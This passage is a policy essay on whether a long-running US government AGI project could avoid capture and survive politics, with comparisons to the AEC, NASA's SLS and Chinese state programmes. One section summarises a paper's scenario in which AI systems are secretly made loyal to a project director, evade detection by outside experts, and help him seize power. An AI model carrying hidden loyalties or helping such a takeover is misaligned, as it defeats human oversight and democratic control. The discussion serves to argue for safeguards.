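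Few accusations of regulatory capture would pass this test. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares until Congress deregulated the industry, comes closest. Stigler had noted that the board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

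Defining the public interest is the hardest part. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the purposes of laws that Congress has passed, presidents have signed and courts have upheld. Critics of an AGI agency could then start from its legal purpose, provided that Congress stated it clearly.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with entirely different regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. An AGI project that wasted a tenth of its budget on favoured contractors might still be worth having in 2035. The same favouritism could do much more damage ten years later if it affected who could use the project's AI.

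### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest American precedent, because it was a civilian agency with a monopoly on a decisive technology. It took over the atomic programme from the Army in 1947 and relied on contractors to run most of its laboratories and weapons factories. When Congress let private companies own nuclear power stations in 1954, it made the AEC responsible for both promoting the new industry and deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to license, two jobs that were hard to combine.

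Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Secrecy also strengthened the committee, because few other members of Congress knew enough to challenge it. Several of its leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee.

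The committee was often keener on nuclear power than the electricity companies were. Many companies hesitated in the 1950s because reactors were expensive and an accident might bankrupt them. Democrats on the committee wanted the government to build reactors itself. In 1957 Congress instead limited total liability for a nuclear accident to about $560 million and agreed to pay up to $500 million of that from public funds.

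The AEC's two jobs soon came into conflict over a reactor planned near Detroit. In June 1956 the agency's safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The AEC kept the report from the public and approved construction in August. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, had told the Joint Committee about the advisers' doubts, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish such reports and hold hearings. Labour unions challenged the permit but lost in the Supreme Court. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but nobody was hurt.

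By the early 1970s, outsiders were paying much more attention to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the AEC was not properly applying a new environmental law. In small-scale tests, emergency cooling water had failed to reach the core of a model reactor, and some of the agency's own experts criticised its safety rules at the long hearings that followed. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because the oil crisis had made lawmakers want a broader energy agency. It gave the licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and weapons work to a separate agency. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lost its power over legislation in 1977.

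Companies may not have captured the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as thoroughly as its reputation suggests. In the Detroit case, the agency did favour a company over its own safety advisers. But the 1954 law told the agency to promote nuclear power, so critics who define the public interest by that law can find support for either side of the dispute. The industry is also hard to blame for a policy that the AEC and the congressional Joint Committee wanted before most companies did. There is better evidence that legislators and staff steered the agency toward their own ambitions, although it would be hard to show that they knowingly put those ambitions ahead of the public interest.

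The Joint Committee's behaviour is the most worrying part of this history for an AGI project. Congress created it as a specialist overseer with excellent access to secrets, and it became the agency's main ally. Outsiders eventually broke up the arrangement twenty years after the 1954 law, which is two years longer than the baseline case lasts.

### A rocket with suppliers in more than 40 states

Congress has protected NASA's Space Launch System rocket from two presidents. In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling NASA's existing plan to return to the Moon and relying more on private launch companies. Congress responded with a law requiring NASA to build a large new rocket by the end of 2016, using existing contracts, workers and Space Shuttle parts where practicable. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah said that only solid-fuel motors, which a company in his state made, could realistically meet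 the bill's requirements.

The rocket first flew in November 2022, almost six years late. That March, NASA's inspector general had told Congress that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems but excluding development costs. In 2023 the inspector general found that contracts for the boosters and engines were about $6 billion over their planned cost and more than six years behind schedule. A 2024 audit estimated that a launch tower for a later version of the rocket, ordered in 2019 under a $383 million contract, could cost $2.7 billion.

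Congress kept the programme, which has suppliers in more than 40 states, despite these figures. When the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to retire the rocket after its third flight, Congress provided $4.1 billion for a fourth and fifth flight.

Carpenter's definition of the public interest works badly here. NASA did roughly what the 2010 law told it to do, so by that standard nobody captured the agency. But legislators had written their own states' interests into the law. If the public interest is to explore the Moon at a reasonable cost, the law moved policy away from it, and some of the legislators responsible said openly whom they were helping. It is less clear how much the contractors caused this, since members of Congress had their own reasons to want the jobs.

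The capture was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the rocket works and the programme kept skilled teams together. An AGI project that spread its work widely to win votes would also become hard to change. If researchers found in 2035 that its main method had failed, members of Congress from 40 states would have reason to keep funding the data centres built for it.

### Industry influence on AI policy

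*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines industry influence on AI policy through 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. They mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and were less concerned about the kind of capture Stigler described, in which strict rules keep out new companies.

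In 15 interviews, experts said that companies were shaping which issues policymakers discussed. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of the information that officials received. An AGI agency would be exposed to all of these, especially control of information, because it would depend on contractors to tell it what their systems could do.

This is a small study of opinions. The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible kinds of influence, which may have prompted some of their answers. All the interviews took place before President Trump's second term and the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so even people who agreed on the facts might disagree about whether a policy served the public.

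Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are far more alarmed, and call the situation an emergency in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. They also say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. News articles are a poor guide to that anyway, because journalists seldom report on meetings where nothing improper happened. Still, appeals to the national interest were among the most common justifications they found for industry-friendly policies, and the contractors on a project founded to beat China could make that appeal every year.

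Companies and their leaders are also spending heavily on elections. Birhane and colleagues mention a new super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future, as the committee is called, favours light regulation and said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

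These sums are small compared with a $100 billion project. If $200 million of political spending helped a group of companies win an extra 1 per cent of one year's budget, they would get back five times what they spent. But the companies now disagree publicly, and each has reason to expose a rival's special treatment. A merger of the leading laboratories would make them a single contractor with one set of interests.

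Other groups might soon start paying attention too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, lawyers, doctors, banks and media companies could all try to sway a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their incomes. By the 2030s, many powerful groups might be watching an AGI agency. That would make it harder for contractors to control the agency, but the new groups would want to protect themselves and would not necessarily defend the public.

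### The president's power to dismiss its leaders

Congress used to protect some agencies from presidents by giving their leaders fixed terms. The law that created the Atomic Energy Commission let a president remove its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. An AGI agency probably could not have the same protection now.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law let a president remove FTC commissioners only for the same three reasons that had applied to the AEC's commissioners. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent in which the Supreme Court had upheld that law. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned what remained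 of the precedent.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. An AGI agency that signed contracts, enforced security rules and built military systems would almost certainly use executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

The justices left some exceptions open. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) explains that the Court voted five to four in a separate case to uphold protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the founders' belief that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. An AGI agency could not claim a similar history. The Court also accepted that a body with no executive power might fall outside the rule, so Congress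 might be able to protect members of a panel from removal if the panel only studied the project's models and published reports, but it could not order the project to stop.

It is also unclear how many people below the top a president can dismiss. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* quotes a lawyer at a conservative legal group who thinks the ruling applies to apolitical specialists, including those who work on nuclear weapons. If he is right, a president could also dismiss a government scientist who reported that a model was dangerous.

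The ruling weakens part of the argument about early supporters. Each new president could replace the agency's leaders on the first day, so leaders appointed in 2027 would have no legal right to keep their jobs in 2045. Contractors would lose some of their allies in the agency with each replacement. But a president could also install loyal leaders just before decisive capabilities arrived, and Congress could not prevent this by giving the existing leaders long terms. The Senate could refuse to confirm the replacements, although presidents often fill vacancies with acting officials for months.

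### When one person could take control for good

The majority's reasoning in *Slaughter* relies on voters being able to replace a president who misuses an agency. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could take this power away from voters. Every past ruler has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to help with a coup. A ruler whose AI systems could do all of these people's work would no longer need their consent.

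Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. AI systems in the government or the armed forces might openly obey one leader. They might be secretly loyal to someone. Or a few people might have sole use of AI far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

They use an imaginary government programme, Project Prometheus, to illustrate how these conditions could combine. The programme puts all leading American AI work under one director in 2030. The director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later model. Outside experts can't detect it, because the project is too far ahead of them. The armed forces then install the project's AI throughout their drones,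 tanks and communications networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and the director declares himself head of state.

The president in this story can legally dismiss the director, but the order would be useless because the machines would not carry it out. The power to remove officials protects the country only while the people and systems that enforce the law obey it.

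Davidson and colleagues do not say how likely this scenario is. It requires both AI that surpasses the best human experts in several fields and armed forces that rely on machines they cannot fully check. The head of a private company could also plant secret loyalties, and might find it easier than a government leader would, because chief executives face fewer formal checks. A single project would be more dangerous than several, partly because the whole government would depend on one supplier.

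Control could also become decisive quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress in four months. If that happened in 2045, a small group inside the project could gain a huge advantage before an oversight committee next met.

Davidson and colleagues would prefer not to centralise AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does centralise it, they want congressional committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several people to approve its most important decisions. They would have the project share its best systems with many independent groups, and the armed forces buy AI from more than one developer. They also suggest requiring the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders. After *Slaughter*,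 the Senate can still vote on appointments, but a law requiring its consent to removals would almost certainly fail in court.

A leader seizing power might abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think the safeguards would still help, because some are hard for one person to remove and because people may never try to seize power if no clear opportunity arises.

Ordinary capture could make such an opportunity more likely, even though a contractor that overcharges the government and a senator who wants a data centre are not planning a coup. A committee that depends on the project for jobs may not ask why the project's director needs private access to the best model. Having several overseers also offers less protection if they all benefit from the same budget.

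### Would a hurried agency be any safer?

Supporters of an early start can reply that waiting might make capture worse. An agency founded in a crisis in 2043 would have no experienced auditors, no settled rules for contracts, and no officials used to saying no to companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect people from a new technology may invite capture, because they must rely on the companies that dominate it for expertise.

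The Second World War offers some support for this reply. The US government filled many senior production jobs with "dollar-a-year men", business executives who took a token government salary while their companies kept paying them. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman criticised the arrangement in 1942 because the executives tended to favour large companies. About two-thirds of military contracts by value went to 100 companies. But the system also produced weapons very quickly, so a government in a hurry might well accept the same trade-off.

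An early agency would have more time to go wrong, but outsiders would also have more time to correct it. Suppose it has a 3 per cent chance of being captured each year. If capture is permanent, it has a 42 per cent chance of being under improper control after eighteen years. A crisis agency that faces a 20 per cent risk in each of two years has a slightly lower chance, 36 per cent.

The comparison changes if outsiders can sometimes free a captured agency.

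| Yearly chance that outsiders reverse capture | Chance that the early agency is captured after 18 years |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 42% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 21% |

These figures are invented, but they show that an early start could be safer even if reform were fairly rare. The early agency would do better than the hurried one if the yearly chance of reform were above about 2 per cent. The AEC had one big reform in the twenty years after 1954, which might suggest a yearly rate of about 5 per cent, although a single case is very weak evidence. Reform would become much harder if the agency already had the kind of AI that Davidson and colleagues describe.

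The agency's early size would also affect who controls it. A standby organisation with $5 billion a year would give contractors and members of Congress much less to fight over than a $100 billion sprint. It could use the years before a crisis to train independent auditors and learn which companies gave it honest advice. But it would also attract less scrutiny, so a few companies could gain influence over it with little effort. If its budget then grew twentyfold in a crisis, those companies would be best placed to receive the new money.

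## Can China sustain a long state AI programme better?

A supporter of a national AGI project might accept that elections and lapsed budgets would endanger it, but reply that the United States has to try anyway because a rival that kept stopping and starting would fall behind China. China has no competitive elections, so if its leaders decided in 2027 to spend eighteen years building AGI, no opposition party could cancel the work.

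The case for China is partly right. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's hierarchy can coordinate laws, permits and local trials faster than a democracy once leaders call an industry strategic. Robotaxis run in more than 20 Chinese cities but had permission to operate commercially in only six American ones, although American companies began testing years earlier. This is evidence that China can move quickly, but it doesn't show that China can keep a programme on course for two decades.

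China's leadership will almost certainly change before 2045 too. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012 and has faced no presidential term limit since 2018, but he would turn 92 in 2045. The Party has no settled way of choosing his successor. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the next leaders reversed much of his economic policy within a few years. China may therefore change leaders less often than the United States, but one of those changes could be more disruptive than an ordinary US election.

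### Plans, funds and guidance

China has issued five-year plans since 1953. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030, and the baseline case would last until the end of the eighteenth. Paul Triolo, a China analyst writing for DigiChina, describes today's plans as high-level guidance. Ministries, provinces, state banks and companies work out the details.

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, shows how the Chinese government hopes to support slow research. The government promises to start major science projects for 2035 early, try longer funding cycles for basic research and tolerate failure. It also promises companies that lead national projects more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners.

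China has had a long-term plan specifically for AI since 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the government wanted the country's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) by 2030. It also wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan let companies choose the technology and made the state responsible for planning, support and regulation. Such broad goals are easy to keep as the technology changes. When large language models took off about five years later, officials could count them toward the same targets, whereas a plan to build one particular system would have been out of date.

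The government also invests through funds that outlast a single budget. In 2025 it set up the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which backs young technology companies and has a planned life of twenty years. Congress has not created a close equivalent for AI.

Much of the rest is guidance, which makes the government's preferred choice the cheapest. Charles Sun, another DigiChina contributor, gives several examples. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 per cent cheaper than their real price when agencies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50 per cent less for electricity. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the new plan was final, because public contracts increasingly depended on doing so. Sun worries that these subsidies may be steering everyone toward the wrong technology.

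### What Beijing wants from AI companies

China's new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous one, but most of what it says about AI concerns using it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) says officials want AI to be widely used at home in ways they can monitor and steer. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption and robotics than about AGI. Chan thinks this is partly because Chinese companies have less computing power and money.

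Beijing also wants some control over where the technology goes. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The journalist Chan reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) that companies could face restrictions on exporting models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), and would not be able to export core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. Foreign customers could still use the models online (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Days later, an account linked to state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

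No centralized Chinese AGI project is publicly known. The closest thing to one in the plan is a promise to explore "pathways towards general AI", and experts disagree about what the Chinese phrase means. Johanna Costigan, an editor of DigiChina's collection, reads it as AI with many uses. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reads it as AGI, because the plan covers general-purpose language models separately. ChinaTalk still describes Chinese work on AGI as a bottom-up movement, in contrast to a Manhattan Project.

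Others think the government is more committed. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top priority within increasingly centralized Party planning. Its evidence includes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes AGI as a goal of the national government. The Party is paying more attention to the subject. In November 2026 its theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

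These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can want AGI and support an institute that studies it while leaving most of the work to competing companies. A secret project is also possible, but nobody can use it as evidence of how long China sticks to its plans.

### The chip fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is a better test. China set it up in 2014 to buy shares in chip companies and reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

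| Phase | Began | Money raised | Main emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2014 | 138.72 billion yuan | Large chip manufacturers |
| Second | 2019 | 204.15 billion yuan | More of the supply chain, including equipment and materials |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Bottlenecks where China still depends on foreign technology |

The three phases of China's Chip Big Fund total about $95 billion, slightly less than one year of a $100 billion sprint, so the fund doesn't show whether China is willing to spend on that scale for long. The total is based on the sums in China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, converted at the exchange rate implied by Caixin Global's (2024) figure of $47.5 billion for the third phase.

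TechNode (2022) counts the manufacturers SMIC and YMTC among the fund's successes. In 2023 SMIC was making a phone processor for Huawei with a process similar to one that Taiwan's TSMC had put into mass production five years earlier. This was impressive for a company that could not buy the most advanced machines, but it was well short of self-sufficiency. The fund was also not the only cause of these successes, because American export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Fortune (2024) describes the results of China's earlier chip efforts as mixed, with some notable failures.

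In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency began announcing investigations into the people who ran the fund. Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022) counted at least six current and former executives within a month. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had led its management company for its first six years and was later expelled from the Party. The agency also investigated Xiao Yaqing, the industry minister. The South China Morning Post wrote that the scandal might prove as big as the one in 2006, when China's first home-grown computer chip turned out to be a fake.

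Less than two years after the first arrests, the government launched a third phase as large as the first two combined, which is good evidence that China can persist. An American programme whose president and main fund manager were under investigation might well have lost its next vote in Congress.

But the lack of opposition may also have let the problem grow. The investigations became public eight years after the fund began, and no rival party or independent legislature could have held hearings earlier. Stigler's logic applies in China too, since a few insiders had a lot to gain from the fund and hardly anyone outside could examine it.

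The fund survived partly by changing. Each phase raised its own money and had its own priorities, and the first is now selling its holdings while the third buys new ones. For more than a decade, China has kept to the aim of making its own chips, but it has replaced the managers and revised the strategy.

### Electric cars, solar panels and a space station

Long state support has worked better for electric cars. China began a national research programme on them in 2001. In 2009 the government set a target of enough factory capacity to make 500,000 electric and hybrid vehicles a year by 2011, but companies sold only about 8,000 electric and plug-in vehicles that year. In 2016 the finance ministry caught bus makers claiming about a billion yuan in subsidies they were not entitled to. The government tightened the rules but kept its national purchase subsidy through 2022. Sales of electric and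 plug-in vehicles reached nearly 13 million in 2024.

A government facing an election in 2012 might have given up. But persistence was only one reason for the success. Engineers already knew how to build an electric car, dozens of companies competed to build a better one, and drivers could tell which were worth buying, so officials did not have to pick the winner. AI companies also sell products that customers can judge, so the same approach could support ordinary AI for many years. It would help less with a project whose main result was due in 2045 and whose design nobody yet knew.

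China's solar power has grown faster than planners expected. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar, notes in DigiChina's collection that the country added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025. Yet the new plan does little to replace coal. Wallace says that laying off miners and cutting off companies that pay local taxes is politically hard even without elections.

Local officials can also follow a national plan in wasteful ways. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant, writes in the same collection that they rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. Beijing is now trying to regain control over where companies build them.

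China's space station is probably the best example of its ability to sustain a long state programme. Leaders approved a three-step programme of human spaceflight in 1992, put the first Chinese astronaut in orbit in 2003 and finished the station in 2022. They kept to the goal for thirty years, through two changes of top leader. America's space station took almost as long, from 1984 to the end of main construction in 2011, but the House came within one vote of ending it. China's programme seems to have faced much less risk of cancellation. It also had visible successes every few years, and Soviet and American engineers had already shown that space stations were possible.

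Persistence does harm when the policy is wrong. China limited most urban couples to one child for about 35 years, and kept the limit long after demographers began to warn that the population would age and shrink. Suppose a state's first method for building AGI turns out to be a dead end. In an invented example, a programme with a 70 per cent chance of lasting until 2045 and a 50 per cent chance of changing its method in time has a 35 per cent chance of doing both. A less secure programme, with a 40 per cent chance of lasting but an 80 per cent chance of changing its method, does almost as well, at 32 per cent. A government that rarely cancels anything could therefore lose most of that advantage by being slow to admit mistakes.

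### Why Beijing might not take over its laboratories

The Cairo Review argues that China is more likely to steer its AI companies than to seize them. Beijing can already influence them through licences, data rules, state contracts and access to computing power, so it has less need for ownership than Washington does. A takeover could also damage what made the companies useful. The best researchers might leave, new models might come out more slowly, and managers might serve their bureaucratic superiors instead of their customers. Privileged access to state computing power might not make up for these losses. China's leaders seem to share this concern, since their policies stress pay reform, freedom to change jobs and support for private companies.

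The Cairo Review says Beijing could change its mind about seizing AI companies if a vital laboratory resisted guidance, a serious AI accident occurred, a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or companies moved their computing abroad. It could also do so if there were evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to use tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal seizure.

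The contrary view is that China could centralize very quickly if it chose to. In a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Johnson (2025) sees the pursuit of AGI as a contest between political systems and thinks Beijing is combining AGI research with wide adoption in a single strategy. The Party can also act quickly against private business. In July 2021 it barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which no American president could do by decree, and a large industry collapsed within months. But destroying an industry is much easier than running one at the frontier of research, and the tutoring ban does not show that China could take over a leading laboratory without losing its best people.

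If the contrary view is right, China's main advantage in the baseline case may be that it could let companies compete through the 2030s and merge them only when AGI looked close. An American government would need new laws and a lot of money to do the same. That would be a reason for Washington to prepare for a late decision, but only a weak reason to start an AGI project in 2027, because there is no known Chinese project to match and an American one might persuade Beijing to start its own.

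China seems less likely than the United States to drop a large programme abruptly, particularly after a scandal or a missed target. The difference is smaller for programmes that American leaders of both parties consider vital, such as nuclear weapons. China's longest-running successful programmes also had broad aims or produced regular results. Neither country has spent $100 billion a year for eighteen years on one research goal that might produce nothing decisive until the end.

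## Can a project be designed to last, or to wait?

A US government that wanted an AGI project to reach the 2040s could shield it from elections, or keep a small organisation ready and expand it later. It could also rely on companies, or start a temporary project and agree in advance when to renegotiate it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments instead delay superintelligence on purpose.

### A programme shielded from elections

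A government AGI project designed to last would have three protections. Congress would fund it for several years at a time, its leaders would serve fixed terms, and its work would be spread across many regions so that many members of Congress had reason to defend it. Congress has tried all three with other agencies. The multiyear contracts proposed by the U.S.-China Commission would provide some of the funding protection.

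Multi-year funding protects a project less than it seems to. In 2022 Congress provided $39 billion over five years to help companies build chip factories. The money survived the change of president in 2025, but President Trump disliked the law and his administration changed the terms. In August 2025 it turned nearly $9 billion promised to Intel into a purchase of about 10 per cent of the company. A new administration could likewise leave an AGI project's five-year budget intact but change what the project is for.

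Congress can also fund an agency outside the annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that this was constitutional. A year later, Congress lowered the cap on those funds by almost half.

Fixed terms offer even less protection. FBI directors have had ten-year terms since 1976, but presidents have dismissed two of them early. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not give the head of an AGI agency stronger protection than that. A long term might still make a dismissal more conspicuous.

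Spreading the work is probably the most effective of the three, as NASA's rocket suggests, but it also does the most to preserve a bad plan. If all three together cut the yearly risk of cancellation from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the chance of lasting until 2045 would rise from 40 to 70 per cent. But if today's methods lack a crucial idea, the project would spend money too early for many more years.

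### A small organisation kept ready

A standby organisation costing $5 billion a year would keep secure buildings, expert staff and draft laws, and would expand only when agreed signs appeared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes some of what this organisation would need. It recommends a team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development, separate from the people who manage that risk. Another group would follow rivals' progress and plan for a theft of model weights, a military threat, a rival's AGI or an attempt by insiders to seize power. These recommendations are for a project already under way, but a standby organisation could write and rehearse the plans years earlier at little cost.

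Buildings and equipment take longer. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a project assembled from existing parts might contain hidden Chinese back doors. Since trustworthy parts take years to obtain, the standby organisation would have to order them long before it knew when it would need them.

Congress could also prepare the legal powers in advance. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems and develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill would not itself authorize nationalization, but it would usefully make officials work out the options and their costs before a crisis. However, "seems likely" is too vague a trigger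 for a sprint, since Lifland and Christiano might say that superintelligence is likely already, while Erdil might disagree for another decade.

The United States has kept its draft agency, the Selective Service System, on standby for decades. The country stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and cut the agency to a tiny staff. President Carter revived registration in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agency still keeps a list of young men for about $30 million a year, but it cannot draft any of them unless Congress passes a new law. It has probably lasted partly because it is cheap and can do so little by itself.

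But keeping a list is much easier than staying at the frontier of AI research. In 2012 the government paid Emergent BioSolutions, a drug manufacturer, to keep a Baltimore factory ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. When the government needed it, the factory spoiled up to 15 million doses of Covid vaccine by contaminating a batch. An AGI standby organisation would need difficult work to do every year, or its staff might be just as unready.

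### What would start the sprint?

A sprint is worth starting when extra money speeds up research, so the trigger could be based on a direct test of that. Twice a year, the standby organisation might ask six teams to build an AI that can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples. Three teams would get $10 million each and three would get $100 million each, and outside scientists would score the systems on hidden tests. The round would count as positive if the better-funded teams' systems made at most half as many errors as the other teams' systems, and did so using at least two different technical methods. Two positive rounds in a row would set off the trigger.

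The tests would cost $660 million a year, about 13 per cent of the standby budget, and would give the staff real research to do. But a team with $100 million has only a thousandth of a sprint's yearly budget, so its results might not hold at the scale of a sprint.

A panel of scientists would run the tests and publish the results, but could not order a sprint. The president would then decide whether to release a $25 billion reserve, enough for three months at the full rate. The project would return to standby unless Congress approved more money during those months. This default matters because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive branch by a resolution that never goes to the president, but Congress can still decline to provide more money.

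A false alarm would cost up to $25 billion, less whatever the government got back by reselling chips. That is five years of the standby budget, but less than a tenth of the $285 billion penalty for a mistaken three-year sprint. If each round had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the 24 rounds between 2027 and 2039 would have a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one. The chance of two in a row would be only about 5 per cent. It would be higher if the same flaw in the tests could cause both, so the panel should change the tests between rounds.

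If a sprint would bring AGI forward by two years, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, waiting six months for a second result could use up a quarter of that gain. A false alarm could also do harm beyond the wasted money. China would see the United States start a crash programme, companies might lose staff and chips to it, and the next president might ignore a genuine alarm.

Congress would be tempted to spend the $25 billion reserve on other things if nobody had touched it for ten years. It has already ordered sales from the national oil reserve to help pay for unrelated spending. If it did the same here, the standby organisation might have expert staff and a good trigger but no money to act when the trigger was met.

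### Leaving the work to companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. In one version, anyone could own ordinary shares. Shares with ten votes each would be reserved for citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, and founders and other important parties might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. A single country might be able to own up to 20 per cent.

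Washington could still regulate the company, vet its staff and even stop it from developing more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalize it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise more believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also give electronic keys to a group of foreign governments, any two-thirds of which could shut down its American data centres if Washington seized the company. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful people in many countries would protect the company because they owned part of it, and that China would have a little less reason to race or to sabotage it.

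This design avoids the eighteen annual budgets, a great advantage during a long wait, but it would still depend on investors who might lose patience and on promises that a later Congress could break. The 50 per cent tax in Senator Sanders's bill is the kind of measure Bostrom wants governments to rule out. Bostrom admits that an AGI company would be a more tempting target than a weapons manufacturer, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

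Bostrom argues that the model compares especially well with projects like the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, if AGI is close, because it uses existing company law and can start at once. That advantage matters less if AGI is eighteen years away, since governments have time to build something new. The fairness argument does not depend on the date. A project owned by the United States would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people, although Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would also have very little influence as shareholders.

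*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues for a much larger government role. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They propose an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, but give no budget. The programme would work with companies and states, teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, build power stations and collect data on how experts solve problems. It would also pay for safety research and for technical approaches that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell think a secret, military project would make the public distrust AI and could push China into a military race. They point out that nuclear power lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

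They do not explain how the programme would survive a change of government, but its ordinary services might help. They compare their plan for small businesses to the agricultural extension offices that advise farmers. Congress set up that system in 1914, and its offices still serve almost every county. Voters would notice if an AI version closed, but they might not notice if Congress kept the local offices and cut the research on new routes to AGI. That research is the part of the programme that a long wait would make most valuable.

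The programme might not stay civilian either. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop gave a 46 per cent chance that military or intelligence agencies would control a successful US government-led project to build very advanced AI, and a 54 per cent chance that civilian departments would.

### A project with an end date

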